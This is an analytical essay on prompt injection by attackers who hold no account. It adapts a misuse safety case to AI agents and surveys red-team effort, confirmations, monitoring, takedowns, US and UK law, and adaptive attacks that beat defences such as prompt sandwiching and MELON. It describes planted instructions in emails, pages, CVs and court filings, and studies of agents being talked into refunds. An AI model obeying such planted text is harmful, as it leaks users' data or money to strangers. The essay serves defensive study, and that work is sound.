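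To measure how much effort a novice needs to get past these safeguards, the developer hires a red team, a group of people who try to defeat them. Team members try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many answers each person gets and how long it takes. Because constant bans would interrupt the search for jailbreaks, the developer adds time to a person's record whenever a ban would have happened, rather than closing the account. A second red team measures how long it takes to get past the identity check and open a new account.

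The developer then turns this effort into an estimate of risk:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting t days succeeds, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The integral averages the chance of success over these lengths of time. Experts have to estimate most of these quantities.

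Safeguards lower the risk by making every step slower. If a novice needs r requests and could make Q of them per day without safeguards, then

p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

where E(r) is the time spent evading the safeguards. Progress that used to take r/Q days now takes E(r) days longer, and some people give up. Finally, the developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant, and the remainder is the harm the assistant adds.

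An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on bans. Suppose 100 people a year make an attempt, each success causes $10 million of damage, and anyone who completes 90 requests has a 10% chance of success. At three requests a day, 90 requests take 30 days. If half of the people persist that long, the expected damage is 100 × 0.5 × 0.10 × $10 million, or $50 million a year.

Now suppose the safeguards add 90 days, 60 of them spent replacing banned accounts, and 4% of people persist for all 120 days. The expected damage falls to $4 million. Without bans, the same work would take 60 days. If 20% of people persist that long, the expected damage is $20 million, five times as much.

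After release, the developer keeps testing and promises to fix any dangerous weakness within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a jailbreak suddenly defeated every safeguard. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a fix within a month would be fast enough.

### The premises without an account

An outside attacker has no account to ban, so the 60 days spent replacing accounts no longer apply. The suspicious activity appears on the victim's account. If the deployer automatically suspended any account whose agent tried to send data to a strange address, it would lock out the victim, and a vandal could get people suspended on purpose.

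Identity checks have the same problem, because they identify the user rather than the attacker. The safety case also has the developer report the worst offenders to the police, which in a hijacking would mean reporting the victim.

The developer in the safety case bans people who repeatedly make suspicious requests, so it needs a record of each person's requests. An outside attacker's message may reach 1,000 accounts once each. Each account then has a normal history with one odd event, and the pattern is visible only if someone compares the accounts.

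Clymer and colleagues also assume that a novice makes a fixed number of requests a day and would gain little from making more. An outside attacker gains from every additional success, and text they plant on a web page produces a new attempt whenever another agent reads it. A daily limit on each user's requests doesn't stop this, because the attempts are spread across users who each stay within the limit.

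An outside attacker can also spread the effort of evading safeguards over many victims. If it takes 100 hours to find a wording that works and 10,000 agents then read it, the attacker has spent 36 seconds per agent. A malicious user who finds a jailbreak that works for every request has a similar advantage, but needs to ask many questions before causing any harm. That gives the developer time to find the jailbreak and train the model against it.

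The red team's requests are harmful whoever makes them, so a classifier can look for harmful content. An outside attacker may tell the agent to forward an email or pay an invoice, which is harmful only because the user didn't ask for it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a simpler argument, the "inability" safety case, in which the developer claims that the model isn't capable enough to help with the harm. The developer of an email assistant can't claim this, because people use the assistant for its ability to read and send email.

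Clymer and colleagues treat the red team's results as a cautious estimate because its members are more skilled than a typical novice and have at least the same resources. But outside attackers include professional criminals and possibly intelligence agencies, and the red team may not outperform them. Clymer and colleagues also assume a fixed number of independent attempts a year. That number could rise quickly if targeting gets cheaper, and the attempts may not be independent, because agents that run on the same model may all fail against the same text.

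The one-month deadline works because a novice needs weeks or months, but a hijacked agent can leak a mailbox's contents in one session. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to justify where a few requests can cause significant harm, and leave fast-moving threats as an open question.

Lastly, the developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant. Because hijacking requires the assistant, the developer has little to subtract for this kind of attack. It could reasonably subtract something for thieves who would otherwise have phished the same people, but it would need to know how many there are.

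### Rehearsal and other contact with the deployer

An outside attacker doesn't interact with the system when planting the text, but often does beforehand. Radware's researchers rewrote their email to Deep Research many times before it worked reliably. An attacker who practises this way on an ordinary account is a user of the system while practising, and the deployer could notice that the account keeps asking its agent to read slightly different versions of the same hidden instruction.

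Account controls make this practice more expensive. If an attacker needs 200 tries and the deployer closes each account after 20, the attacker needs ten accounts, which would cost $200 at $20 each. But the attacker pays this only once per campaign, however many agents later read the text. The controls also help only if the deployer can tell attackers from developers and security researchers who test agents in the same way for good reasons.

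The attacker can avoid accounts by practising on an open-weight model, whose published parameters let anyone run a copy. Nobody else sees these attempts. But a text that works on the practice model may fail on the target, just as some of Wang and Saxena's false headlines failed on other models. Closing the accounts used for practice might therefore lower an attack's compliance rate even if it doesn't prevent the attack.

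Clymer and colleagues let their red team use other AI models, search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, since a real misuser could. A red team simulating outside attackers would need the same freedom, plus ordinary accounts on the product it attacks.

Some outside attackers also have contact with the deployer after planting their text. In Check Point's demonstration, the attacker collected the stolen Gmail data through a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI could have closed. Others have accounts with a different company. The person who attacked Cline probably needed a GitHub account to file a bug report, and an attacker who posts a review needs an account on the travel site. GitHub or the travel site can ban these attackers, but neither sees what the agent did after reading their text.

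### Who takes the risk and who suffers

A malicious user chooses to do harm, accepts the risk of getting caught, and mostly hurts other people. When an outside attacker hijacks an agent, the user is one of the victims. The user agreed to let the agent read their mail, and may even have accepted terms that mention the danger, but did not agree to the attack. Some users had less choice about using the agent because their employer installed it.

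An attack can harm the deployer as well as the user, through refunds, investigations and lost customers. It can also harm people whose messages are in the user's inbox, such as the patients of a doctor who uses an assistant to sort email.

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes people whose instructions the model should act on from people whose interests it should care about. If a patient and an attacker both email the doctor, neither can give the assistant orders, but the assistant should still protect the patient's privacy.

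An outside attacker can harm people other than the user, which limits how much a deployer can leave to the user's choice. A shopper who turns off payment confirmations mostly risks their own money. A doctor who turns off checks on outgoing email also risks the patients' private information, and the patients gain nothing from the time the doctor saves.

### Refusals, confirmations and monitoring

A model can handle a malicious user's dangerous request by refusing it. But if an agent stopped working whenever it found an instruction planted by an outside attacker, anyone able to send an email could prevent it from summarising the user's inbox. It is better for the agent to ignore the instruction, finish the user's task and tell the user what it found.

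The usefulness of confirmations changes even more. Asking a malicious user to confirm an action is pointless, because they will say yes. A victim user is on the deployer's side and can stop the attack, because they know whether they wanted to make a payment and the attacker can't change that.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. A user has authorised ChatGPT to pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking, but the bank details can still be a reason for the model to stop. The example fits the invoice fraud that Barracuda described.

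But people get tired of warnings. Suppose an agent asks for approval 20 times each working day, or about 5,000 times a year, and one of those requests is the result of an attack. If the user reads one in ten carefully, they have a 10% chance of catching the attack. Now suppose the agent asks only before it pays a new recipient or sends data to a new address, which happens about 100 times a year, and the user reads half of these requests carefully. The chance rises to 50%, as long as the attack involves one of those two actions. The reading rates are invented, but they illustrate how asking less often could protect people better.

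An agent can also ask the user less often if the two agree on limits in advance. In a second Model Spec example reported by Clubic, ChatGPT has to book a business trip to London and first proposes a budget of at most $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours. It must not exceed these limits, even if doing so would benefit the user. The user decides only once, but an attacker could still take money within the budget, for example by steering the booking to an overpriced hotel.

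In the misuse safety case, monitoring means watching a user who has reason to hide what they are doing. In an outside attack, the deployer can look for a gap between what the user asked for and what the agent does, such as when the user asks for an inbox summary and the agent contacts an unknown web address. The victim will usually be glad to help, and is often the only person who can say for certain that they never asked for the action.

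A dishonest user who wants an agent to do something forbidden could exploit this by writing the instruction on a web page, sending their own agent to read it and then claiming to be a victim. If a deployer excused every account whose agent had read a planted instruction, some malicious users would start planting them. Their records would look much like those of real victims unless the deployer could find out who wrote the page.

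### Customers, job applicants and employees

Some attackers are partly users and partly outsiders.

| Attacker | Account the deployer can close | Identity | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | Yes | Known if the deployer checks | Mostly people outside the conversation |
| Customer manipulating a shop's agent | Usually | Often known from the order | The shop and its other customers |
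| Applicant who hides instructions in a CV | Sometimes, on the application site | Real name, needed to take the job | The employer and honest applicants |
| Employee who plants text in a shared file | Yes, a work account | Known to the employer | The employer and colleagues |
| Outside attacker | No, except perhaps for rehearsal | Usually unknown | The user, the deployer and people in the user's data |

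Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tested whether customers could talk a service agent into breaking its rules, such as by giving an undeserved refund. The test used 100 scripted messages across ten kinds of business and five models. Two AI judges scored each reply from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a success for the customer.

Attacks succeeded about 56% of the time against agents for airlines, 28% for hotel front desks and only about 2% for second-hand marketplaces. After adjusting for the type of business and the judge, the success rate ranged from 6.5% against Claude Opus 4.1 to 26.5% against DeepSeek v3.2. The most successful technique was to split a request into harmless-looking parts and have the agent combine them, which worked about 26% of the time.

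Zhang calls these messages direct prompt injection, though they are closer to jailbreaks, since the customer is the agent's own user. The test gave the agent no tools and covered only its first reply, so it measured whether the agent agreed to a refund, not whether it paid one. The ranking is also rough, because the test used only about ten scripts per business. The two judges, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were among the models tested.

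Account controls work fairly well against such customers. The shop knows who received the refund, can often take it back, and can refuse to serve the person again. These controls don't prevent the first refund, so the weakness that Clymer and colleagues acknowledge also applies here, but each loss is small.

A customer may also use an agent to argue with a company. In another example that Clubic reports from the Model Spec, a user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. ChatGPT must not invent a death in the family. It should admit that it failed and ask whether the user wants to pay. To the airline, the customer's assistant is another outsider whose claims it has to check.

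Job applicants are outsiders because they submit a document and never use the screening tool themselves. Unlike most outside attackers, they can't stay anonymous, because they must apply under their own name to benefit. An employer that finds hidden text in a CV can reject the applicant. This is a weak deterrent for someone who sends the same CV to 200 employers, unless the employers share an application site that can close the applicant's account.

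The same employee can be a malicious user of one agent and an outside attacker of another. They are a malicious user if they ask their own assistant to copy the customer list, but a third party to the finance department's agent if they write an instruction in a shared spreadsheet, hoping that agent will obey it. Anthropic defines users and operators (its word for deployers) by their role in the conversation, not by who they are, and the same rule fits here.

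Employees know which agents the company uses, who approves payments and what a normal request looks like, while an outsider has to research these things. But the employer has more power over employees than over anyone else in the table. It can check who edited the spreadsheet, and it can dismiss or sue that person. A safety case that relies on these controls should not assume that they also work against a stranger who has broken into an employee's account, because the records would point to the employee.

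### What AI companies say about other people's text

AI companies publish rankings of whose instructions their models should follow, and these give third-party text no authority of its own. OpenAI's Model Spec has had such a rule since its first version, which *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes as telling the model to treat instructions in such text as information.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec treated being misled by a third party, for example through instructions hidden in a website, as one form of the model pursuing the wrong goal (OpenAI, 2025). According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the version of 29 October 2026 lists three sources of risk: manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. This separates outside attackers from malicious users, as the safety argument requires.

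According to Mowshowitz, the ranking of whose instructions take priority is essentially unchanged. However, OpenAI has moved the rule about controlling side effects, such as unintended changes to files, from the highest level to one that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the move but reports that it may make little practical difference. To resist prompt injection, the model must now be sure that a sentence loosening this rule really came from the user.

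Anthropic uses the term "conversational inputs" for documents, search results and tool outputs, and says Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly, but should take their presence into account when deciding what the user would want. Claude can therefore still consider a hotel page's request that late guests phone ahead. Anthropic also asks Claude to judge the source, trusting a well-established programming tool more than a low-quality website. This is sensible, though an attacker whose text appears on a reputable site may benefit from the site's reputation.

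Anthropic gives more trust to parties with more responsibility and accountability, and this is roughly how the two kinds of attacker differ. Operators must accept its usage policies, and so become responsible for how people use Claude on their platforms. An outside attacker who plants an instruction has accepted no such policies, and often nobody can hold them to account.

Both companies warn that their models don't always behave as described. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) says that the new Model Spec describes intended behaviour, and quotes OpenAI's statement that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. A deployer can use these documents to define what counts as a failure, but needs tests to measure how often failures happen.

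The rules also depend on the surrounding software to label text correctly. The "Summarize with AI" buttons and the bug-report titles in Cline's prompt both put a stranger's words in the part of the input reserved for people with authority, so a model that followed its developer's rules could still have obeyed the stranger.

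## What can be done against an attacker who holds no account?

A deployer can't ban an attacker who has no account with it, but the attacker usually depends on other companies. A planted web page needs a host and a domain name, and often a place in search results. A thief also needs somewhere to receive the money. The companies that supply these things can close an account for breaking their terms, without proving a crime or identifying the attacker. Closing accounts works best against theft through public pages and hardly at all against a single tailored email. Police and courts have done little so far, and it is unsettled whether planting text for an agent to obey is a computer crime.

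### Who can act, and how fast

The speeds below are rough judgements based on how such companies and courts handle ordinary spam and fraud.

| Who can act | On what ground | How fast | Useful against | Little use against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web host | Terms of service | Hours to days after a report | Scam pages | Email |
| Domain registrar | Contract, if the site serves phishing or malware | Days | Sites built for fraud | Text on a legitimate site |
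| Search index | Spam rules | Days | Pages that agents find by searching | Links sent directly |
| Advertising network | Advertising rules | Before publication, if the review works | Scam adverts | Anything outside adverts |
| Review platform | Content rules | Minutes to days | Planted reviews | Sellers' own websites |
| Email provider | Spam and abuse rules | Seconds for a filter, hours to close a sender's account | Bulk mailings | One tailored email |
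| Package registry | Malware rules | Hours | Altered software | Attacks that use only text |
| Payment processor | Fraud rules | Hours to weeks | Theft by card or transfer | Cryptocurrency, promotion, spying |
| Police | Criminal law | Months to years | Large thefts by people they can find | Anonymous attackers abroad |
| Civil courts | Fraud, contract, trade secrets | Weeks to years | People with a known name and assets | Anonymous attackers |

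Registrars can act on fewer cases than hosts. Since 2024, ICANN, which coordinates domain names, has required registrars to act on phishing, malware and similar abuse, but an instruction to an AI agent may not qualify. Two of the sites that Unit 42 listed were subdomains of a shared hosting service. A registrar could stop them only by suspending the whole service, whereas the host can remove one customer.

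Even quick action can come after the damage, as it did for the people who downloaded the altered version of Cline.

### Why planted text stays up

Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on only 285 hosts in their Common Crawl sample. If writing to one site takes ten minutes, one person could contact them all in about 48 hours of work. Most of the pages had carried an instruction for at least a year, so few people seem to be contacting the sites.

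On 179 of those hosts, the operators planted the text themselves, so a complaint would go to the person who wrote it. Their hosting companies could overrule them but have little reason to lose a customer over text that asks for random numbers. On the other 106 hosts, employers added the text in job adverts (25 hosts) or visitors added it in comments (81 hosts). The operators of these sites could delete it, but some employers want it there to catch automated applications.

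The long lifetimes therefore mostly show that nobody minds pranks and copyright notices. It would be more useful to know whether fraudulent pages stay up. Unit 42 published 16 web addresses and three payment links, two on Stripe and one on PayPal. It also shared its findings with the other members of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that exchange indicators of attack, such as addresses and links, so that their products can block them. Unit 42 does not report any host removing a page or any payment processor closing an account. Companies seldom announce such actions, but anyone could check by revisiting the addresses and links.

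Shared lists of addresses can also do harm. Unit 42's list includes scams, but also a spa's website and an article on accessibility whose author told AI systems to print "cabbage" five million times. A security product that blocked every address on the list would cut people off from the article because of a joke. A listed address is more useful with a note of the page's instructions to agents.

### Payment accounts

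Closing the PayPal account that was meant to receive the $5,000 would have disabled the instruction on both sites that carried it, and on any undiscovered page with the same link. A thief can copy a page to a new address for a few dollars, but needs another identity or another money mule to open a new payment account.

In the example of wide planting, a thief who spent $1,000 earned $2,500 when 2.5% of agents complied. If the payments arrived at a steady rate, the thief would lose money if the processor closed the account before 40% of them had come in ($1,000 ÷ $2,500). So the processor doesn't have to be very fast, as long as someone reports the link.

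Payment processors can do nothing about cryptocurrency payments, or about sellers who plant promotional text but take normal payments for real goods. They could also punish the wrong people, perhaps including the owner of the 3D model site that asked agents for a donation.

### Search engines, adverts and reviews

Search engines have dealt with hidden text before. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, points out that 25 years ago site owners were using white text on a white background to improve their rankings. Google's spam rules now forbid hidden text intended to manipulate rankings, and Google can demote or remove pages that use it.

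The rules only partly fit planted instructions. Most of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were in places that browsers never display, but honest sites also put text for machines there. A ban on hidden text would also not cover an instruction in plain view. Still, dropping a page from the search index would hurt an attacker like the operator of the fake library, who relied on search to reach agents.

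A company that runs both a search engine and an AI assistant, as Google does, can also keep a suspicious page out of what the assistant reads while leaving it in the search results that people see. It can do this without deciding whether the page's owner broke a rule.

Advertising networks can reject the fake military glasses because the product is a scam, whether or not the page contains hidden text. They could also refuse any advert with instructions for the reviewing AI, since an honest advertiser has no reason to include them. Neither Unit 42 nor *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026), which is written for the advertising trade, mentions a network with such a rule. Rijo does warn that adverts, reviews and seller listings appear on the same screen as trusted parts of a page.

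Review platforms can delete suspicious text, but an attacker may not need text. Rijo describes a test in which researchers changed only a product's image, not its text or ratings. The product's selection rate rose from 10% to about 77%. A moderator searching the listing for planted instructions would have found none.

### A single email

A tailored email has no public page to take down, and its recipient may never report it. The email provider can close the sender's account, but the attacker may need it only once. The email Barracuda described came from a public-sector domain, so blocking the domain would also have blocked genuine mail.

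The destination of the stolen data is easier to act on. The attack on Superhuman sent emails to a Google Form, which Google could have closed, and other attacks used a server that its host could have shut down. Somebody has to notice the theft first, so closing the form or server protects later victims only if the attacker uses it again.

### Is it a crime in the US?

As of late 2026, no one was publicly known to have been prosecuted in the US or the UK for planting instructions for someone else's AI agent to follow, so lawyers have to argue from older cases.

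The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or to exceed authorised access, and obtain information. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down for a particular person. Khanna, in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, a policy article by an undergraduate, argues that someone who plants text never passes through a gate, because they write on their own page and the agent that reads it has the user's permission. The legal scholars Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, also note that a duped third party unintentionally does the accessing, which limits the attacker's liability. They still think there is a reasonable case that prompt injection violates the CFAA.

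A prosecutor could rely on 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), a general federal rule that makes a person who willfully causes someone else to do a criminal act as guilty as if they had done it themselves. A stranger who logged into the finance director's mailbox and copied the messages would be committing an offence. By this argument, so would a stranger who got the director's AI assistant to copy them.

Defence lawyers could point to *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a dispute over an AI agent that shopped on Amazon for its users. According to Ropes & Gray's *Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means for Agentic AI* (2026), the court held, on the facts of that case, that the user, not the AI tool, accesses the website. If the same is true when an assistant reads mail, the user accesses the mailbox with full authorisation. Ropes & Gray adds that it may matter whether the user's device or the AI contacts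 the other server. Planting the same email could then be a crime with one assistant but not with another.

Some scholars compare prompt injection to SQL injection, which involves typing database commands into a web form and is widely regarded as illegal. Kilovaty (2024) argues in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* that the two are similar enough for prompt injection to count as unauthorised access. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) calls it a stretch to treat clever questions to a model as hacking. Both papers discuss users who get round a model's restrictions, not strangers who plant text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also calls the comparison misleading, because databases can keep commands separate from data and language models can't. A court may therefore find no technical barrier that the attacker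 bypassed.

The CFAA also makes it a crime to knowingly cause the transmission of a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. This provision doesn't require the attacker to access anything. Albert and colleagues cite a court that defined these words as something sent to a computer to make it do something, which describes a planted instruction well. An instruction to delete a database would qualify if an agent obeyed it. An instruction to leak a mailbox probably would not, because courts generally don't treat disclosure as damage.

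The prosecutor would also have to prove that the author intended the damage, which is difficult if the text looks like a joke. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) points out that people who plant text cannot control whether or when an agent reads it. A defendant might use that point, but someone who scatters nails on a road can also intend damage without choosing which car is hit.

Thefts of money may be easier to prosecute as wire fraud, which covers schemes that use electronic communications to get money by deception. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) predicts that prosecutors will add this charge to CFAA charges when someone tricks a machine-learning system. Selling a person a worthless licence key for $3 is plainly fraud. It is less clear whether a lie told to an agent deceives its user.

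Victims can also bring civil claims if they can find someone to sue. A civil claim under the CFAA generally requires a loss of at least $5,000, and Albert and colleagues read *Van Buren* as limiting loss to technological harm, so money sent to a thief might not count. Companies may have another route through trade secret law. In its alert *Prompt Injection Hacking*, the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend thinks courts would probably treat prompt injection as an improper way to obtain a trade secret, though none has settled the question.

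Khanna proposes that Congress amend the CFAA to cover cases where an attacker makes an authorised system act outside its user's aims. Deployers are easy to find, unlike the attacker, and he would also make them liable if they fail to take reasonable precautions. He compares this to the US Federal Trade Commission's 2003 settlement with the clothing company Guess over SQL injection.

### Is it a crime in the UK?

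The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is a better fit. Section 1 applies to anyone who "causes a computer to perform any function" in order to gain access that they know is unauthorised. The attacker doesn't have to operate the computer. The intent also doesn't have to concern any particular computer or data, so the offence can cover someone who plants text for whichever agent reads it.

Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer or its data, including acts a person causes to be done. Recklessness is enough, so "it was only a joke" is a weaker defence than in the US. The maximum sentence is two years under section 1 and ten years under section 3. Section 3A covers people who make or supply tools for these offences, which could include sellers of software that hides instructions in emails.

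A defendant could argue that the access was authorised because the user had given the agent permission. The counterargument that the user had given the attacker no permission seems stronger, but no known case has tested it. When money is stolen, English prosecutors may not need the Computer Misuse Act, because the Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements submitted to a machine, even if no person is involved.

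The table applies these rules to four kinds of planted instruction. The entries are judgements, not settled law.

| Planted instruction | US access offence | US damage offence | Fraud | Computer Misuse Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email that makes an assistant leak the inbox | Disputed | Unlikely | Possible, if the data has value | Likely |
| A page that gets agents to delete a database | Unlikely | Likely if an agent obeys and the author intended it | No | Likely, even if the author was only reckless |
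| A page that gets agents to buy a worthless licence | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| A page that makes crawlers print nonsense | Unlikely | Doubtful | No | Doubtful |

### Two courts that punished hidden text

The known penalties for planted instructions come from judges who punished people in their own courts. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, August 2026) reports that Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit, hid instructions in a court document. The lawsuit, *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, was about alleged privacy violations and discrimination, not AI. In tiny white type, Elliott told any AI model reviewing the document to agree with him.

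The court noticed odd white space in the document. Elliott hid more messages in later filings, including "hi" and a link to a SpongeBob clip. He told Koebler that the hidden text was an "audit" to find out whether the court used AI, which it does not. According to Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden "Prompt-Injection" Text In Filings*, the judge ruled on 6 August that the attempt deserved a penalty even though no AI had read the text. The judge compared the hidden text to a private message to him that the other side cannot see or answer. Elliott can no longer file electronically and must bring paper documents to the court in person.

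The judge found no US decision on the same point and cited one from Brazil. Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* describes how two lawyers there hid text telling a labour court's AI system to treat their filing leniently. The system flagged the passage before the model processed it. In May 2026, the court fined the lawyers 10% of the sum in dispute, about $16,000, and referred them to the bar.

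Both judges knew who had written the text and had power over that person, so neither needed a hacking law or proof that a model had followed it. An employer that screens CVs or a journal that reviews papers is in a similar position, but nobody has that power over an anonymous stranger who emails one finance director.

### Site owners who write to crawlers

Most instructions addressed to AI on the open web come from site owners, many of whom want to keep AI systems away from their content. If hosts and search engines removed all such instructions, they would mainly hurt these site owners.

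Website owners who write text to keep agents out have a fair argument, since they are writing on their own pages for visitors they did not invite. For years, they have used robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to avoid, but Khodayari and colleagues note that AI agents don't consistently respect it. The law may not help much either. Wu (2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal district court barred Perplexity from using its agent to shop on Amazon for users. According to Ropes & Gray, the CFAA offers limited protection against unwanted agents after a later decision that the user does the accessing. Owners who can't keep agents out through the courts have more reason to try to do it with text on their pages. That text may also be protected speech, a defence that Albert and colleagues consider for prompts.

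Defenders can also plant text to stop intruders. Schneier's *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* cites researchers at the security company Tracebit, who put text next to passwords and keys stored on Amazon's cloud. The text asked for something that AI models must refuse to do, which often made an AI hacking agent shut down.

Nonsense meant for a scraper may also reach a blind reader whose assistant is summarising the page. Hidden instructions also work badly as protection. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that they create friction and disruption more than they control agents. If hiding instructions becomes a normal way to protect content, thieves who do it can more easily claim that they were protecting theirs.

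It seems best to draw the line according to what the owner asks the agent to do. Owners should be free to ask an agent to leave or not to reuse their text. A demand for random numbers spoils a summary of the owner's own page, which is annoying but tolerable. A command to delete the visitor's files or spend their money goes much too far, whatever the owner's reasons. Property law similarly distinguishes a locked gate from a trap that injures trespassers. Deployers can help by having their agents respect polite notices and tell the user about them, which would give owners less reason to plant harsher instructions.

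### Attackers in other countries

An attacker can live in one country, rent a server in another and hijack the agent of someone in a third. The UK's Computer Misuse Act applies wherever the attacker was, as long as the offence has at least one significant link with the UK. Police still have to identify the attacker and get help from the government of the attacker's country, which will not help if it ordered the attack.

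Civil courts can sometimes act against attackers whose names are unknown. Microsoft, for example, has sued unnamed defendants and obtained court orders to take over the domains they used for phishing and botnets. Similar lawsuits could work against a network of fake shops aimed at agents, but they would cost far too much to be worthwhile against one site with a $3 payment link.

Tracing the money is usually the best way to find the attacker, but it may lead only to a money mule. In the Cline case, there was no payment to trace.

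### How much deterrence to count

Suppose a thief expects to make $5,000 from an attack and would consider being caught as bad as losing $200,000. The expected punishment outweighs the gain only if the chance of being caught is above 2.5%. With no known prosecutions, a thief abroad has little reason to think the risk is that high. A safety argument should therefore give no credit for criminal law against anonymous outsiders until there are convictions. It can give some credit where attackers have to use their real names, as job applicants, employees and litigants do, provided the organisation looks for hidden text and penalises the people it catches.

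Taking down pages and closing accounts reduces what an attack earns, even if it doesn't deter the attacker. A deployer can count this reduction if it has measured it, for example by recording how long payment processors took to act on its last 50 reports. It should count the reduction only for attacks that depend on those processors, which excludes attacks by spies, vandals and most sellers.

A deployer also has to avoid counting deterrence twice. The number of attacks it has seen already reflects whatever fear of punishment exists, so an argument that starts from that number and subtracts more for deterrence would understate the risk.

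Deployers can increase the share of thefts that payment processors can stop. If an agent can pay only by card, not in cryptocurrency, a thief has to use an account that somebody can close.

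## How should a safety case describe attackers who never touch the system?

A safety case for an AI agent needs separate claims about untargeted and targeted attackers, because each claim needs different evidence. For untargeted attacks, a deployer can count the instructions people plant for any agent to find, measure how often its own agents obey them, and add a margin for growth. The deployer can observe almost no targeted attacks, so it has to state what the attacker knows, how many tries they get and how much they can spend, then test the agent under those conditions. Both claims need an expiry date, because attackers adapt to what agents can do.

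Security researchers disagree about whether to start by assuming a capable attacker who studies the defence or by estimating the harm that existing attackers are likely to do.

### The argument for assuming a capable attacker

A deployer's logs mostly show attacks by people who never studied its defences. A later attacker can read the published description of a defence, practise on their own account and change whatever fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) acted as this kind of attacker to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

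The attacks used a simple loop. The attacker tries several texts, checks how well each one worked, then keeps the best and rewrites them. The loop was run either by software or by people, including more than 500 participants in an online competition.

One defence, called prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. Attacks from a public test set succeeded as little as 1% of the time against this defence and a similar one, but an automated search for attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One successful attack presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to finish before it could do what the user wanted, so repeating the user's request didn't help.

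The attacker's knowledge of the defence also matters. A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions as before. The automated search beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust. It can only show that the testers failed to break it, so the strength of the evidence depends on how hard they tried. Automated testing alone may not be enough. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together broke every scenario.

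But the researchers gave their attackers a large computing budget and deliberately did not study how hard each defence was to break. Their 90% figure is evidence of what a determined attacker can achieve, but not of how many such attackers exist or whether anyone would put that much effort into a particular person's inbox.

### The argument for counting the attackers who exist

Herley argues that there are too few criminals for most users to face one who keeps trying until something works. He adds that assuming everyone does leads to absurd advice, because anything short of a complete defence would then be worthless and defenders would have no basis for choosing between precautions. The assumption also fails to explain why most people ignore most security advice and still escape regular harm.

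Herley wants defenders to rank attacks by the harm they probably do to the whole population. Everyone needs protection from attacks that take little extra effort to extend to more people, since those reach everyone, while attacks that take work for each victim are candidates for low priority.

This gives a deployer with a limited budget a way to decide what to fix first. However, Herley covers only attackers who want money, and he accepts that some judgements will have to be made in hindsight. He says defenders should add protection once criminals are clearly profiting from an attack. Waiting for that is riskier with attacks on inboxes, because so few of them would come to light.

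The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Nasr and colleagues ask whether attackers can break a defence, while Herley asks how often they will. Nasr and colleagues recommend keeping detectors they had beaten, since these still stop some unsophisticated attacks.

The disagreement is about whether past attacks predict future ones. Herley has reason to think they do, because attackers' costs and limited gains change slowly for ordinary phishing. But for AI agents, targeting is getting cheaper and users are granting more privilege. Counting attackers is therefore a reasonable basis for a claim about the next few months, but a poor one for the next few years.

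### One compliance rate, two kinds of risk

If agents follow an injected instruction 1% of the time and 100,000 agents each read it once, about 1,000 will obey. An attacker who wants one particular victim gains nothing from the other 99,999 readers, but can keep trying against that victim's agent.

If each try has a chance p of working, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one works is

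P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.01 and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.

| Compliance rate | Agents captured if 100,000 read the text once | One victim, 15 tries | One victim, 100 tries | One victim, 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 1.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 14% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 54% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

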